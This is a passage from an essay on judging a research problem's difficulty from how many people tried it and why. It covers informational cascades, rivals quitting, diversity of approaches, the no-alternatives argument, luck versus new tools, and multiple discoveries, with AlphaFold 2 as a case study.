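Obscurity is different because researchers who have never heard of a problem cannot have rejected it as too hard, so their absence is no evidence of difficulty. The forgotten Erdős problems were neglected because they were obscure. In the first row of the table, an observer who learned that a problem had been obscure should move from 77% to about 52%.

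### When researchers copy each other

When two hundred researchers work on a problem, each may have judged independently that it was worth trying, or two may have done so and the rest copied them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how most people can end up copying others even when everyone is rational and nobody cares about fitting in.

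In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, which here means taking up a problem. The problem is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. Each person has a private opinion with the same known probability of being right. People can see what earlier people decided, but not their opinions. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first researcher follows her own opinion. If she enters, the second enters too if his opinion is favourable, and tosses a coin if it isn't. If both have entered, the third should enter even if her opinion is unfavourable, because the two earlier decisions outweigh it. Later researchers therefore learn nothing about her opinion from her decision, so the fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. This is an informational cascade, and it can just as easily keep everyone away.

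If each researcher's private opinion is right 75% of the time, a cascade reaches the right conclusion about 81% of the time, while two researchers who independently form the same opinion are right 90% of the time. So a thousand people who entered through a cascade are weaker evidence that a problem is worthwhile than two people who separately judged it worthwhile.

A crowd formed by imitation is still some evidence, unlike one formed by fashion alone. If "worthwhile" means "tractable" and the earlier chances of failure apply, opinions that are right 75% of the time give the crowded problem a 42% chance of being hard and the neglected one 82%. If opinions are right only 55% of the time, the chances are 70% and 59%, so the order reverses again. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the first few people knew, which we can't infer from the size of the crowd.

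A cascade can begin with one person. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed person decides first, everybody else copies. When a famous mathematician announces that she is working on a problem and fifty others join her, an observer may have learned only her opinion of it. A large grant programme can have the same effect if the funder judged the problem solvable and the applicants chose it for the funding.

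The model leaves out two features of research that should weaken cascades. Researchers publish their reasons as well as their decisions, so later researchers can weigh those reasons against their own. They also compete, so each new arrival lowers everyone else's chance of winning, whereas in the model the payoff from a choice doesn't depend on how many others make it.

Even so, Bikhchandani and colleagues think that scientific theories can spread by cascade. Few physicists can examine the evidence for every major theory, so they have to rely on what others have accepted, and the reputation of a theory's first supporters matters. Researchers probably choose problems in a similar way, since nobody has time to check whether each one is worth working on.

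Cascades are also fragile. Once one has begun, a public result slightly less informative than a single private opinion can be enough to make people use their own judgement again. If private opinions are right 75% of the time, an average of one public result per thousand people raises the chance of ending in the right cascade from 81% to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. If a field empties after one modest negative result, it would be a mistake to count each departure as an independent judgement that the problem is hopeless.

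### What it means when a rival stays or quits

People already working on a problem keep deciding whether to continue, and those decisions are also evidence. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, model two firms racing to make the same invention. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm starts with private information about how promising the project is, pays a running cost to stay in, and cannot return after quitting. Each firm can see whether its rival is still in the race, but not what the rival knows.

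As time passes without an invention, both firms become more pessimistic. A firm with less favorable private information quits sooner, so a rival still working after two years probably began with fairly favorable information, which is encouraging. When the rival quits, the remaining firm can work out from the date how unfavorable the rival's information was, and its estimate of the project's chances drops suddenly.

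Moscarini and Squintani give an example using the gamma model from the previous section. Each firm's private information is equivalent to having seen one success after a certain wait, and a longer wait is worse news. Suppose both firms start from a gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 4 years, and firm A's private wait was 2 years. Both have now worked for 2 years without success, which adds 4 years of failed effort. A knows that firm B would have quit by now if B's private wait had been longer than 10 years. Averaging over the waits B could have had, A estimates a success rate of 0.23 per year.

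Then B quits, which shows that its private wait was 10 years. With two private successes added to a, and all the waiting and failed effort added to b, A's estimate becomes

(1 + 2)/(4 + 2 + 10 + 4) = 0.15

A's estimate has fallen by about a third, although nothing has happened in its own laboratory. If A needs a rate of at least 0.16 to cover its costs, it quits immediately. If it had known B's information from the start, it would have quit after about 1.4 years. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse, since each firm stays partly because it overestimates what the other knows.

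A firm with bad information may also quit too early, and realise its mistake when it sees its better-informed rival carry on. A single departure can therefore make a problem look harder than it is, especially if the remaining researchers could have followed and did not.

When two firms with different costs quit at nearly the same time, that is some evidence that one was relying on the other. If all their information had been public, the less efficient firm would almost always have quit first and the other only later. Moscarini and Squintani cite the fifth-generation computer projects as an example of several teams taking up the same line of research and then dropping it. Programmes in Japan, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe pursued massively parallel machines in the 1980s and gave up around the early 1990s, after the few machines they had built failed commercially. The teams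 may have copied each other in quitting, but they could also all see the poor sales, so the timing is only weak evidence of copying.

Firms can also copy a rival's decision to enter. In the model, a firm with middling information enters only if its rival does, and Moscarini and Squintani say that such imitation is very common in real research races. An observer who treats the two entries as independent signs of confidence therefore counts some of the evidence twice.

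Academic research differs from this race in that people return to problems they had dropped, work on several at once and publish partial results. A mathematician who moves to another topic for a year gives a much weaker signal than a company that dismisses a research team.

### How to find out why people came

Since the same headcount can mean opposite things, an observer should look for changes in headcount whose cause is known, such as a change in funding. Suppose a government starts a large programme on a disease because the disease has become common, without considering whether a cure is any closer. The arrival of researchers who come for the money is then not evidence that the problem is solvable, and the observer can treat their failure as evidence of difficulty without adjusting for why they came, as in the fashion row of the table. Growth in AI alignment research raises the same question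 of why the researchers came.

If the programme ends for budgetary reasons and people leave, their leaving is not evidence that the problem is hard either. Those who stay without the money are more informative, because they probably still think the problem is worth their time. If people leave while the money is still there, they may have learned something discouraging.

Differences between places can also help show whether researchers are copying each other. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that the rate of tonsil removal in England in 1938 ranged from half the national average in some regions to three times that average in others. The only explanation anyone could find was a difference in medical opinion. If researchers in two countries have the same tools, papers and rewards, but a problem is crowded in one country and ignored in the other, copying is a likely explanation for at least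 some of the crowd.

When researchers started working on the problem also matters. If most started after a new technique or a partial result appeared, they may have had good reason to think the problem had become easier. If they started after a famous person did, and no new result explains the timing, they were more likely copying that person.

Researchers seldom write papers about methods that got nowhere, so a problem can look neglected when many people have tried it and left. Secrecy may also affect how much researchers try. In the model in *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2021), competition reduces experimentation, and sharing results can increase it. So a crowd of secretive competitors may have done less useful work than its size suggests.

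Suppose an observer learns that a crowd of researchers once worked on a seemingly neglected problem and published nothing. If researchers choose problems by fashion, the probability that this one is hard rises from 52% to 75%. But if they can judge solvability, the probability falls from 77% to 60%, because the problem once looked solvable enough to attract a crowd.

That fall doesn't account for the crowd having given up. If researchers who have failed are three times as likely to abandon a hard problem as a tractable one, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 60% to 82%. If they left because their grants ran out, it stays at 60%. The observer would have to ask them why they stopped and what they had tried.

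## Was the problem hard, or were the approaches wrong?

Suppose the observer asks and learns that all the researchers tried the same approach. The problem may be hard, but the approach may also have been one that would fail even on an easy problem. Wu, the source of the definition of difficulty as a success rate, worked out how much a failure should count towards each explanation.

In Wu's model, only valid approaches can succeed, and they do so at a rate λ that depends on whether the problem is easy or hard. The solver thinks of approaches one at a time, each at a cost. Each approach is valid with probability ν, independently of the others.

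The probability that K units of effort on one approach all fail is

S(K) = 1 − ν + ν e^(−λK)

In S(K), 1 − ν is the chance that the approach is flawed, and the rest is the chance that it is valid but the solver has been unlucky so far. More effort shrinks only the second part, so S(K) never falls below 1 − ν.

Let S_H and S_E be this probability for a hard and an easy problem. If the solver began with probability δ that the problem is hard, and has now spent K units on each of N approaches without success, the probability that it is hard becomes

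δ S_H(K)^N / (δ S_H(K)^N + (1 − δ) S_E(K)^N)

Suppose half of all approaches are valid, and the observer initially thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 2 per unit of effort if the problem is easy and 1 if it is hard, so it takes an average of half a unit of effort to solve an easy problem and one unit to solve a hard one.

If researchers put five units of effort into a single approach, they fail 50.3% of the time on a hard problem and 50.0% of the time on an easy one. Failure therefore barely changes the probability that the problem is hard, from 50% to 50.2%. If they instead put one unit into each of five approaches, they fail 15.0% of the time on a hard problem and 5.9% of the time on an easy one, so failure raises that probability from 50% to 71.7%.

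| Approaches tried | Effort on each | Chance of a solution beforehand | Probability of "hard" after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 73% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 1 | 90% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 93% | 83.3% |

Total effort is the same in every row. A valid approach needs far less than five units, even on a hard problem, so after five units of failure the single approach is 99.7% likely to be flawed. A flawed approach fails on easy and hard problems alike, so its failure is no evidence of whether this problem is hard. If everyone had known that the approach was valid, the same five units of failure would have raised the probability that the problem is hard to 99.3%.

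### More work on the same approaches

With these figures, no amount of failed work on one approach can raise the probability that the problem is hard above 54.7%. That probability peaks after about 0.9 units of work and then falls. Up to that point, failure is somewhat more likely on a hard problem because a valid approach takes longer there. Beyond it, a valid approach would probably have worked on either kind of problem, so the observer increasingly attributes the failure to the approach.

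The same happens with several approaches. After one unit of failed effort on each of five, the probability that the problem is hard is 71.7%. If the researchers think of no new approach and keep working on the same five, it drops to 63.3% after two units on each, 55.7% after three and 50.8% after five. After these 25 units in total, the observer is almost back at the prior, but has learned that all five approaches are probably flawed. The probability that all five are flawed was 3% at the start, 30% after one unit on each, and 98% after five.

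In the earlier models, more failure never made a problem look easier. Here it can, because the observer can also attribute failure to a wrong approach. Wu concludes that as long as hard problems are slow to solve but not impossible, a solver who was willing to start will always eventually become willing to try another new approach, even if they would never have started had they known the problem was hard.

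The result changes if "hard" means impossible. A hard problem then always stays unsolved, while an easy one stays unsolved after an approach is exhausted only if that approach was flawed. When half of approaches are valid, each exhausted approach doubles the odds that the problem is impossible. A starting probability of 50% rises to 67% after one exhausted approach and 97% after five, and further work on the same approaches never lowers it. In this case, Wu's solver eventually stops looking for new approaches.

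Hard problems might also have fewer valid approaches. Wu's more general version of the model covers this by letting each approach have its own success rate, drawn from a better distribution if the problem is easy. Suppose 80% of approaches are valid on an easy problem and 20% on a hard one, with the same success rate for all valid approaches. Exhausting a single approach then multiplies the odds of "hard" by 4, which takes even odds to 80%. An observer should therefore consider what would make the problem hard before dismissing a crowd's failure on one approach as weak evidence. The failure is nearly uninformative if a hard problem would just make a valid approach take twice as long, but it is quite strong evidence if valid approaches would be rare, even though it covers only one approach.

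### Why solvers return to abandoned approaches

Wu's benchmark is the case where everyone knows how hard the problem is, so work on one approach provides no evidence about the others. The best policy is then to put a fixed amount of effort into one approach, drop it if it hasn't succeeded, think of another, and never go back. The fixed amount is larger when new approaches are hard to find and smaller when valid approaches succeed quickly.

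When the difficulty is unknown, failure on a second approach can make the first look better. In the running example, suppose the solver has spent one unit on the first approach without success. That approach is now 27% likely to be valid if the problem is hard, but 12% if it is easy, because a valid approach to an easy problem would probably have worked. Averaged over the solver's beliefs about difficulty, the probability is 20.1%. If the solver then spends one unit on a second approach and fails, the problem is more likely to be hard, so the 27% gets more weight and the average rises to 20.8%.

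The gain is small because the two rates are close. If the rate on a hard problem were 0.1 instead of 1, the figure for the first approach would rise from 34% to 38% after the second failed, and to 45% after three more failed.

The solver also expects less from approaches nobody has thought of yet. With rates of 2 and 1, the expected success rate of a new approach falls from 0.73 to 0.70 per unit after the second failure, while that of the first approach stays at about 0.26. A new approach is still more promising, but finding one takes effort, and at some point the difference isn't worth that effort.

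In one of Wu's examples, three-quarters of approaches are valid and each new one costs a tenth of the solution's value. The solver spends 1.06 units of effort on the first approach and the same on the second, then splits further effort between them until the total reaches 2.25 before looking for a third. The more approaches the solver has, the more work each one receives before the solver looks for another.

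If researchers return to methods they had dropped, they may have come to think the problem is hard. This is a weak sign, since there are other reasons to go back. Wu points out that solvers who know how hard the problem is may also spend longer on old approaches if their remaining ideas are less promising than the ones they started with.

### How many attempts has a crowd really made?

Wu's formula also shows how much to discount researchers' combined effort for duplication. Suppose 200 researchers each spend a year on the problem in the running example, with 170 using the standard method and ten using each of three alternatives. One unit of effort is ten person-years.

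The standard method has received 17 units, so its failure multiplies the odds of "hard" by 1.00. Each of the three alternatives has received one unit, and its failure multiplies the odds by 1.20. Together, the three alternatives' failures raise the probability of "hard" from 50% to 64%. All the evidence about difficulty therefore comes from 30 of the 200 people. The other 170 usefully showed that the standard method doesn't work, but ten or twenty of them could have shown this almost as clearly. If the 200 people had spread evenly over twenty approaches and all had failed, the probability of "hard" would have risen to 98%.

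This assumes that the approaches fail independently. Often they don't, because methods that look different can rest on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose five teams each put one unit into a different approach, and the observer thinks the approaches are equally likely to be independent or linked, so that either all are valid or none is. If they are independent, the probability that the problem is hard rises to 71.7% after all five teams fail. If they are linked, the teams have in effect put five units into one approach, and the probability rises to only 50.2%.

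The observer should end up at 53.9%, below the midpoint of these two figures (about 61%), because the failure is itself evidence that the approaches were not independent. Five independent approaches would probably have produced a solution, so the failure raises the probability of a shared fate from 50% to 83%. In general, the less likely a group would be to fail if its methods were really different, the more its failure should lead the observer to suspect that they were not.

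Failures of later approaches also tend to be weaker evidence that a problem is hard, because Wu's solver tries the most promising approaches first. If an approach fails after one unit of work, it multiplies the odds of "hard" by 1.20 if it had a 50% chance of being valid, but by only 1.03 if it had a 10% chance. Fifty later failures at 10% therefore raise the odds about as much as seven early failures at 50%.

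To apply any of this, an observer has to measure how diverse the approaches are. Ecologists use a simple index for species diversity that also works here: one divided by the sum of the squared shares of researchers on each approach. For the two hundred researchers, the shares are 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, which gives an effective number of 1.4 approaches. Twenty equal groups would give 20. The index is good for detecting a concentrated field, but putting it straight into Wu's formula would mislead the observer. It drops whenever more people join the standard method, even though their arrival takes nothing away from what the three small groups found. Estimating the effort on each approach separately and multiplying the resulting likelihood ratios is better.

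Deciding what counts as one approach is harder. Sorting researchers by department or technique would probably overstate how varied their approaches are. A better method is to ask what each attempt relies on, and to group together those that would all fail if the same assumption were false. Richard Ngo suggests something similar in *Intuitions about solving hard problems* (2022). He wants anyone proposing a way to align AI to say which part of the proposal is meant to overcome the main difficulty. He doubts, though, that any existing proposal could scale to the hard version of the problem.

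A problem's history can help check the grouping. If a result that ruled out one approach made people abandon three others at the same time, the four were probably variants of one idea. Once a problem has been solved, an observer can also count how many of the competing approaches would have worked and check whether the others failed for the same reason.

### The no-alternatives argument

Philosophers of science have met almost the same ambiguity in studying why scientists sometimes trust a theory they cannot yet test. Part of the reason is that the scientists have searched hard for a rival and found none. From the 1980s, for instance, particle physicists were confident that some version of the Higgs mechanism was right, long before anyone detected the particle it predicts, because they believed nothing else could explain their data.

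Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, argue that this reasoning can be sound. They ask whether a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Their evidence is that nobody has found a rival that fits the same data and constraints. This evidence bears on the theory indirectly, through the number of rivals that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. It can't bear on the theory directly, because the theory doesn't predict how well physicists will do at inventing other theories.

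If a theory has few rivals, a search for them is more likely to fail. The theory is also more likely to be right, because there were fewer wrong ones to pick by mistake. A failed search therefore makes it more probable that rivals are scarce, and so that the theory is adequate. Dawid and colleagues prove that the probability of adequacy must rise under fairly mild assumptions, mainly that the failed search bears on the theory's adequacy only through the number of rivals, and that the difficulty of the search is independent of that number. The proof allows for infinitely many rivals, as long as the observer isn't certain that there are infinitely many.

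The model's fourth quantity covers how difficult the search is and how clever and well equipped the searchers are. A failed search is also evidence that the search is difficult. Dawid and colleagues concede that it may be stronger evidence for this than for the theory, and that this weakens the argument.

Suppose, for illustration, that a theory is equally likely to have few or many rivals, and that the search is equally likely to be easy or difficult. Suppose also that a theory with few rivals has an 80% chance of being adequate, and one with many rivals has a 20% chance.

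| | Chance of finding no rival, easy search | Chance of finding no rival, difficult search |
|---|---|---|
| Few rivals exist | 50% | 95% |
| Many rivals exist | 10% | 90% |

When scientists find no rival, the probability that the theory is adequate rises from 50% to 56%, and the probability that the search was difficult rises from 50% to 76%. The theorem holds, but anyone who heard only that the theory had been "confirmed" would be misled, because the larger change is in the probability that the search was difficult.

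Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, mainly objects that the proof guarantees an increase in probability but not a significant one, and an argument for trusting untested theories needs a significant increase. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies to the charge that only artificially tuned prior beliefs would make the increase significant. He argues that people can plausibly hold the required priors in a successful research field.

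The appeal to a successful field rests on a second argument, from the track record of similar theories. If earlier theories in the same research programme also had no known rivals, and most of them passed when tested, that suggests rivals in this area are generally scarce. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) accepts that scientists may not have been diligent or clever enough to find existing rivals, and that the no-alternatives argument can't be shown to be significant on its own. It therefore combines the argument with the track record.

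In the example, though, nearly all of the increase in the theory's probability comes from the track record. If the track record raises the prior probability that rivals are few from 50% to 90%, that alone raises the theory's probability from 50% to 74%, and the failure to find a rival then adds only two percentage points. It is also reasonable to use the failed search to choose which earlier theories to compare the new one with, but this depends on having enough earlier cases in which people searched about as hard. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) adds that cautious scientists rarely draw a conclusion as strong as the argument's, and usually say only that a theory is the best available.

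Researchers sometimes defend a crowded approach to an unsolved problem in a similar way, by saying that nobody has thought of another. The argument is weaker here because a theory without rivals at least fits the existing data, whereas an approach that has never solved the problem may have no comparable support. The argument's strength also depends on whether anybody looked for another approach. If all two hundred researchers were using the standard method, the lack of alternatives mostly shows that nobody was searching for them. In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, Dawid (2020) argues that taking no-alternatives reasoning seriously should lead scientists to pursue alternative research programmes rather than suppress them.

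A record of past searches would help more than a record of past theories. If past searches usually found existing rivals within a few years, a long search that finds none is good evidence that rivals are scarce. Suppose such a record lowered the probability that the search in the example is difficult from 50% to 10%. With few and many rivals still equally likely before the search, the same failure to find one would raise the theory's probability from 50% to 65% instead of 56%.

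## How can effort, luck and timing be told apart?

The sections so far treated failure as evidence of difficulty. A solution is evidence too, but the effort spent before it may differ from the effort the problem needed. If researchers solve a problem after 100 person-years, they may have been lucky, or a new tool may have made the problem far easier just before they solved it.

Let e(t) be the number of people working on a problem at time t, and let D be its difficulty with the tools that existed when work began. Let k(t) be the factor by which newer tools have multiplied the success rate since then. The rate at which solutions arrive, per year, is

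h(t) = e(t) × k(t)/D

If ten people work on a problem with a difficulty of 500 person-years, they have about a 2% chance of solving it in a year. Timing matters because that chance rises to 33% once a tool makes each person-year 20 times as productive.

Luck comes in because the rate fixes only how probable a solution is, not when it arrives. Add up all the effort until the solution, counting each person-year k times, and the total is

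weighted effort = D × L

The luck factor L is the weighted effort that the solution took divided by the effort it would take on average, so a value below 1 means good luck. For every problem in this model, the chance that L exceeds x is e^(−x).

A single solved problem gives one equation, which is not enough to determine D, k and L even if the effort is known exactly. For example, if researchers fail for 900 person-years, a new tool appears, and they solve the problem after another 100 person-years, at least four explanations fit what happened.

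| Account | Difficulty with old tools | Tool's multiplier | Luck factor | Average effort for a similar problem now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problem, useless tool | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Easy problem, bad luck | 250 | 1 | 4 | 250 |
| Very hard problem, good luck | 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Very hard problem, powerful tool | 10,000 | 91 | 1 | 110 |

Luck as bad as in the second row occurs 1.8% of the time, and luck as good as in the third occurs 9.5%. Neither is rare enough to dismiss, and the forecasts in the last column differ by a factor of about 90.

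### How much luck can hide

Suppose the tools never changed and researchers solved the problem after 100 person-years. The luck factor falls between 0.025 and 3.69 in 95% of cases. Dividing 100 by these two values gives a 95% interval for the difficulty of 27 to 3,950 person-years. The interval extends much further above 100 than below it because good luck can shorten the work to almost nothing.

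With ten similar problems, good and bad luck partly cancel. If they all have the same difficulty and took 1,000 person-years in total, the interval is 59 to 209 person-years. With a hundred such problems and the same average effort per problem, it would be 83 to 123.

A single problem can narrow the interval as much as ten problems can if it has ten equally hard steps that researchers had to find separately. Cotton-Barratt's threshold model has no luck, so a solution at 100 person-years shows that the difficulty was exactly 100 person-years. Most real problems probably fall between this model and one in which the solution depends on a single lucky break.

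The calculation underestimates difficulty if the observer looks only at solved problems, because problems solved through luck are overrepresented among them. Suppose researchers had also spent 100 person-years on each of ten similar problems without solving any. They would then have spent 2,000 person-years in total and found ten solutions, so the best estimate would double to 200 person-years per solution, with an interval of about 117 to 417.

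### Two solutions in one year

Near-simultaneous solutions are a sign of timing, because two teams are unlikely to get lucky at once. Suppose five teams work independently on a problem, each with a success rate of once per 50 years. After one team succeeds, the chance that at least one of the other four succeeds within a year is 8%. If a new tool has raised each team's rate to once a year, the chance is 98%. A second success within a year is therefore about 13 times as likely if the tool made the first success possible as it is if the first team was lucky.

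A year without a second success is even stronger evidence, and it favours luck by about 50 to 1. Both ratios assume that the other teams keep working without learning from the winner, and that somebody records their results.

A second success is weaker evidence for the tool if the winning idea could have leaked. If there is a 50% chance that it leaks and enables another team to succeed within the year, a second success favours the tool by only 1.8 to 1. Poor records weaken the evidence from not finding a second success. If 80% of second successes go unrecorded, perhaps because the losing teams abandon their drafts, a recorded one still favours the tool by 13 to 1, but the absence of one favours luck by only 1.2 to 1.

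Two solutions in a year could also mean that the problem was easy and people had only just started working on it, so the observer has to check how long the teams had been working. If each of the five teams had worked at a rate of one solution a year from the start, there would have been a 99% chance of at least one solution in their first year. Decades of earlier failure would therefore rule out this explanation.

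### The record of multiple discoveries

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "multiples" for discoveries that two or more people make independently. His *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) cites a list of some 150 that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922. Merton thought multiples suggested that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn their attention to it. His explanation combines timing with effort, so we can't tell from a multiple alone which of them changed.

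In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton also took the stronger view that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that those made only once need special explanation. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings, for example, remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. One of Merton's arguments, as the historian John Hedley Brooke describes it, is that scientists' concern for priority suggests that they expect rivals to make the same discoveries. A discovery made only once may therefore be one that others would have made if the winner had not made it first.

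The argument is that losing teams leave no record. This is plausible, but it makes the view hard to refute, because whenever a second discovery is missing, an observer can say that the first one prevented it.

Merton pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely. If each team has a 1 in 50 chance of solving a problem each year, one team has an 18% chance of solving it within ten years, and it takes 12 teams to raise that chance to 90%. Merton warned that funders who cut "wasteful duplication" could remove the conditions that had made discoveries look inevitable.

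He similarly treated a genius as equivalent to many less talented scientists. If one researcher succeeds at the same rate as ten others combined and works alongside those ten, the expected wait for a success doubles without her.

Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that lists of famous cases show only that multiple discovery is possible, because they weren't drawn from a full count of discoveries. He reviews several attempts at such a count. In a 1966 survey of academics, 1.2% said someone had already anticipated their current project. If they were on average halfway through, about 2.5% of projects would be anticipated before completion. For patents, he divides 1,329 disputes over who invented something first by some 6.3 million patents, which gives a rate of about 0.02%.

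If the chance that someone else publishes a project's idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, it is 12%. Clancy thinks the higher rate is plausible for ideas people can see will be important, because many more teams pursue them. This suggests that lists of famous multiples contain many cases where effort was unusually high, so they can't show that tools alone make discoveries inevitable.

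### What chance alone predicts

The psychologist Dean Simonton compiled a list of 1,434 multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) and studied them with a Poisson distribution, which applies when many people each have a small, independent chance of making the same discovery. If the average number of discoverers is one, then 37% of possible discoveries have none, 37% have one, 18% have two and 6% have three. Multiples are therefore common even if chance alone decides which attempts succeed. Simonton later argued that chance is the primary cause of scientific creativity, while genius and the spirit of the times enhance or constrain it.

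The Poisson model doesn't fit well. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compared it with four sets of multiple discoveries: 264 from Merton, 1,434 from Simonton, 880 from an archive of protein structures and 624 they found by analysing citations. In all four, discoveries with many independent discoverers were more common than the model predicts. Li, Lin and Wu conclude that multiples are not independent events, though they still think the pattern supports Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable.

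Another explanation for the long tail is that some discoveries attract more effort or are easier than others. If every attempt is independent but the expected number of discoverers varies, following an exponential distribution with an average of one, 3.1% of discoveries have five or more discoverers, compared with 0.4% when the expected number is always one. The counts follow the same distribution if all discoveries start out alike and each success makes another more likely. Counts of discoverers therefore can't distinguish these two explanations, and an observer needs to know who was working on what and what they had heard.

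### Shared information and missing near-misses

Two teams that solve a problem in the same year have often read the same papers, and may have read each other's. *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023) identifies "twin papers" as papers by different teams that appeared in the same year and share at least half their references. Some of these twins cite each other. The shared reading may have helped make the solution possible, which would make it a form of timing, but it also means that the two successes are not independent.

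Some apparent simultaneous discoveries are the work of the same people. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes a check of 80 highly cited papers that an algorithm had picked out as possible simultaneous discoveries. Of these, 64 were simultaneous discoveries in some sense, but in 30 cases the same authors had spread their findings over several papers, which left only 34 that were independent. The discoveries may also differ in content. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes the objection that energy conservation was not really one simultaneous discovery, but the rapid emergence of elements that people later combined into a theory.

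War cuts research communities off from each other, which provides a rough test of how shared information affects research. Clancy describes how, after the First World War began, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and citations to enemy papers fell by 85%. Judging by paper titles, scientists on the two sides then worked on increasingly different things. If the tools of 1914 had been enough to determine what people discovered next, the two sides' work should have stayed more similar. But they mostly seem to have asked different questions, so this is weak evidence about whether either side would have failed to answer the other's questions.

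Rediscoveries decades apart are also poor evidence of timing. *Re-inventing Willis* lists the branching process, a mathematical model, as invented in 1845–1847 and again in 1873–1875, 1922 and several later years. People could have invented the model at any time in that period, so its reappearances probably depended more on who needed it and had not heard of the earlier work than on timing.

The best records of near-misses come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules by experiment. They deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, which usually keeps it hidden until publication, two to six months later. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these hidden deposits to find races in which each team had finished before it could see the other's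 structure.

They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. About 15% of the losing projects were never published, so a search of publications would have missed them. The count includes only races in which both teams had nearly finished, and a wider window would presumably include more.

The winner was very hard to predict, and low-ranked teams sometimes beat high-ranked ones. Luck therefore played a large part in who came first, but the loser's finished structure shows that the solution didn't depend on the winner's luck. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that lost before depositing anything. These teams more often used the winner's structure to complete their own, so their later successes are weaker evidence of what they could have done alone.

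### Three comparisons

An observer can test whether a tool made problems easier by comparing how many were solved with equal effort before and after it appeared. Suppose researchers spend 50 person-years on each of 20 similar problems and solve one. After a new tool appears, they spend another 50 on each of the remaining 19 and solve eight. If the tool made no difference, the chance that at least eight of the nine solutions would come in the later period is about 2%.

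The remaining problems are likely to be the harder ones, so this comparison tends to understate the tool's effect. It overstates the effect if researchers apply the tool only where it looks promising. Listing the problems before anyone tries the tool avoids this second bias.

Something else may have changed at the same time, such as funding or the quality of researchers. The observer can check by comparing problems the tool can help solve with similar problems it can't. If solutions become more frequent in both groups, the tool is probably not the main reason. If they become more frequent only in the first group, luck and a general increase in effort are both poor explanations.

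Another test is whether outsiders who have the tool succeed where experts without it failed. Outsiders usually know less about the problem, so their success suggests that the tool made up for the missing expertise. Applying AI tools to old conjectures is one version of this test. But outsiders may also bring a different approach that the experts could have tried without the tool. The evidence that the tool mattered is stronger if experts also start succeeding once they have it, and if someone has counted the outsiders who failed.

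### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021) describes how hard it is to predict that shape from the sequence of amino acids, and how much time and money it takes to determine the shape by experiment. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 showed that AI could predict protein structures with experimental accuracy. *Phil Bourne (1953-2026)* (2026) notes that AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank.

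By then the archive held more than 150,000 structures. Most contributors were trying to understand particular proteins, not to build a prediction system, so their work belongs under tools rather than effort on prediction. If each of the 67,297 projects in Hill and Stein's sample had taken only one person-year, a count of prediction researchers would still leave out more than 67,000 person-years of work.

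Equal effort before and after the tool is hard to compare because there was no single tool or date. *Introduction to protein folding for physicists* (2007) already describes the archive and the exponential growth of computing power, thirteen years before AlphaFold 2. Both kept growing, and machine learning improved greatly in the meantime. If timing explains the success, the success rate should rise, but the observer can't attribute that rise to one cause.

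Problems solved by the same tool give clearer evidence about luck. AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the structures of many proteins, each a separate problem. Researchers might guess one structure by luck, but not a large number of them. They could still have been lucky in finding the method, and AlphaFold 2 counts as only one such discovery, however many proteins it works on. The range of plausible estimates for how much effort finding such a method should take is therefore still very wide.

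DeepMind was also an outsider to structural biology, and it succeeded with an archive that the experts had too. This suggests that success required machine learning and computing power, not just the archive. However, DeepMind's team was also unusually skilled and well funded, so the effect of the tools can't be cleanly separated from the effect of the team. Failures are better recorded here than usual, because prediction groups regularly test their methods in an experiment called CASP, submitting predictions before the true structures are public. The 2007 review mentions a public database of all the models submitted to the previous four rounds.

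A second team succeeded within a year. In 2021 academic researchers published RoseTTAFold, a neural network whose accuracy approached AlphaFold 2's. But DeepMind had already outlined its method in public, so the 13-to-1 calculation doesn't apply. RoseTTAFold shows that another team could build such a system after seeing the outline, which is much weaker evidence that someone else was about to succeed anyway.

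Timing looks like a better explanation than luck, but it is less clear which tool mattered most. Retraining AlphaFold 2 on only the structures available in 2007 would help answer this. If it still predicted well, the archive had been large enough for years, and computing power or an idea was missing. If it predicted poorly, the structural biologists who kept adding to the archive probably did more to bring the solution closer than further work on prediction could have at the time.

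## What do open problems in mathematics show about neglect and difficulty?

AlphaFold 2 is a single case, so it is hard to learn much from it about neglect or luck. Mathematics has hundreds of open problems, many with a recorded date, and a correct proof settles a problem for good. Since late 2025, people have run AI systems on long lists of these problems, which shows what happens when somebody tries the neglected ones.

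### How long conjectures stay open

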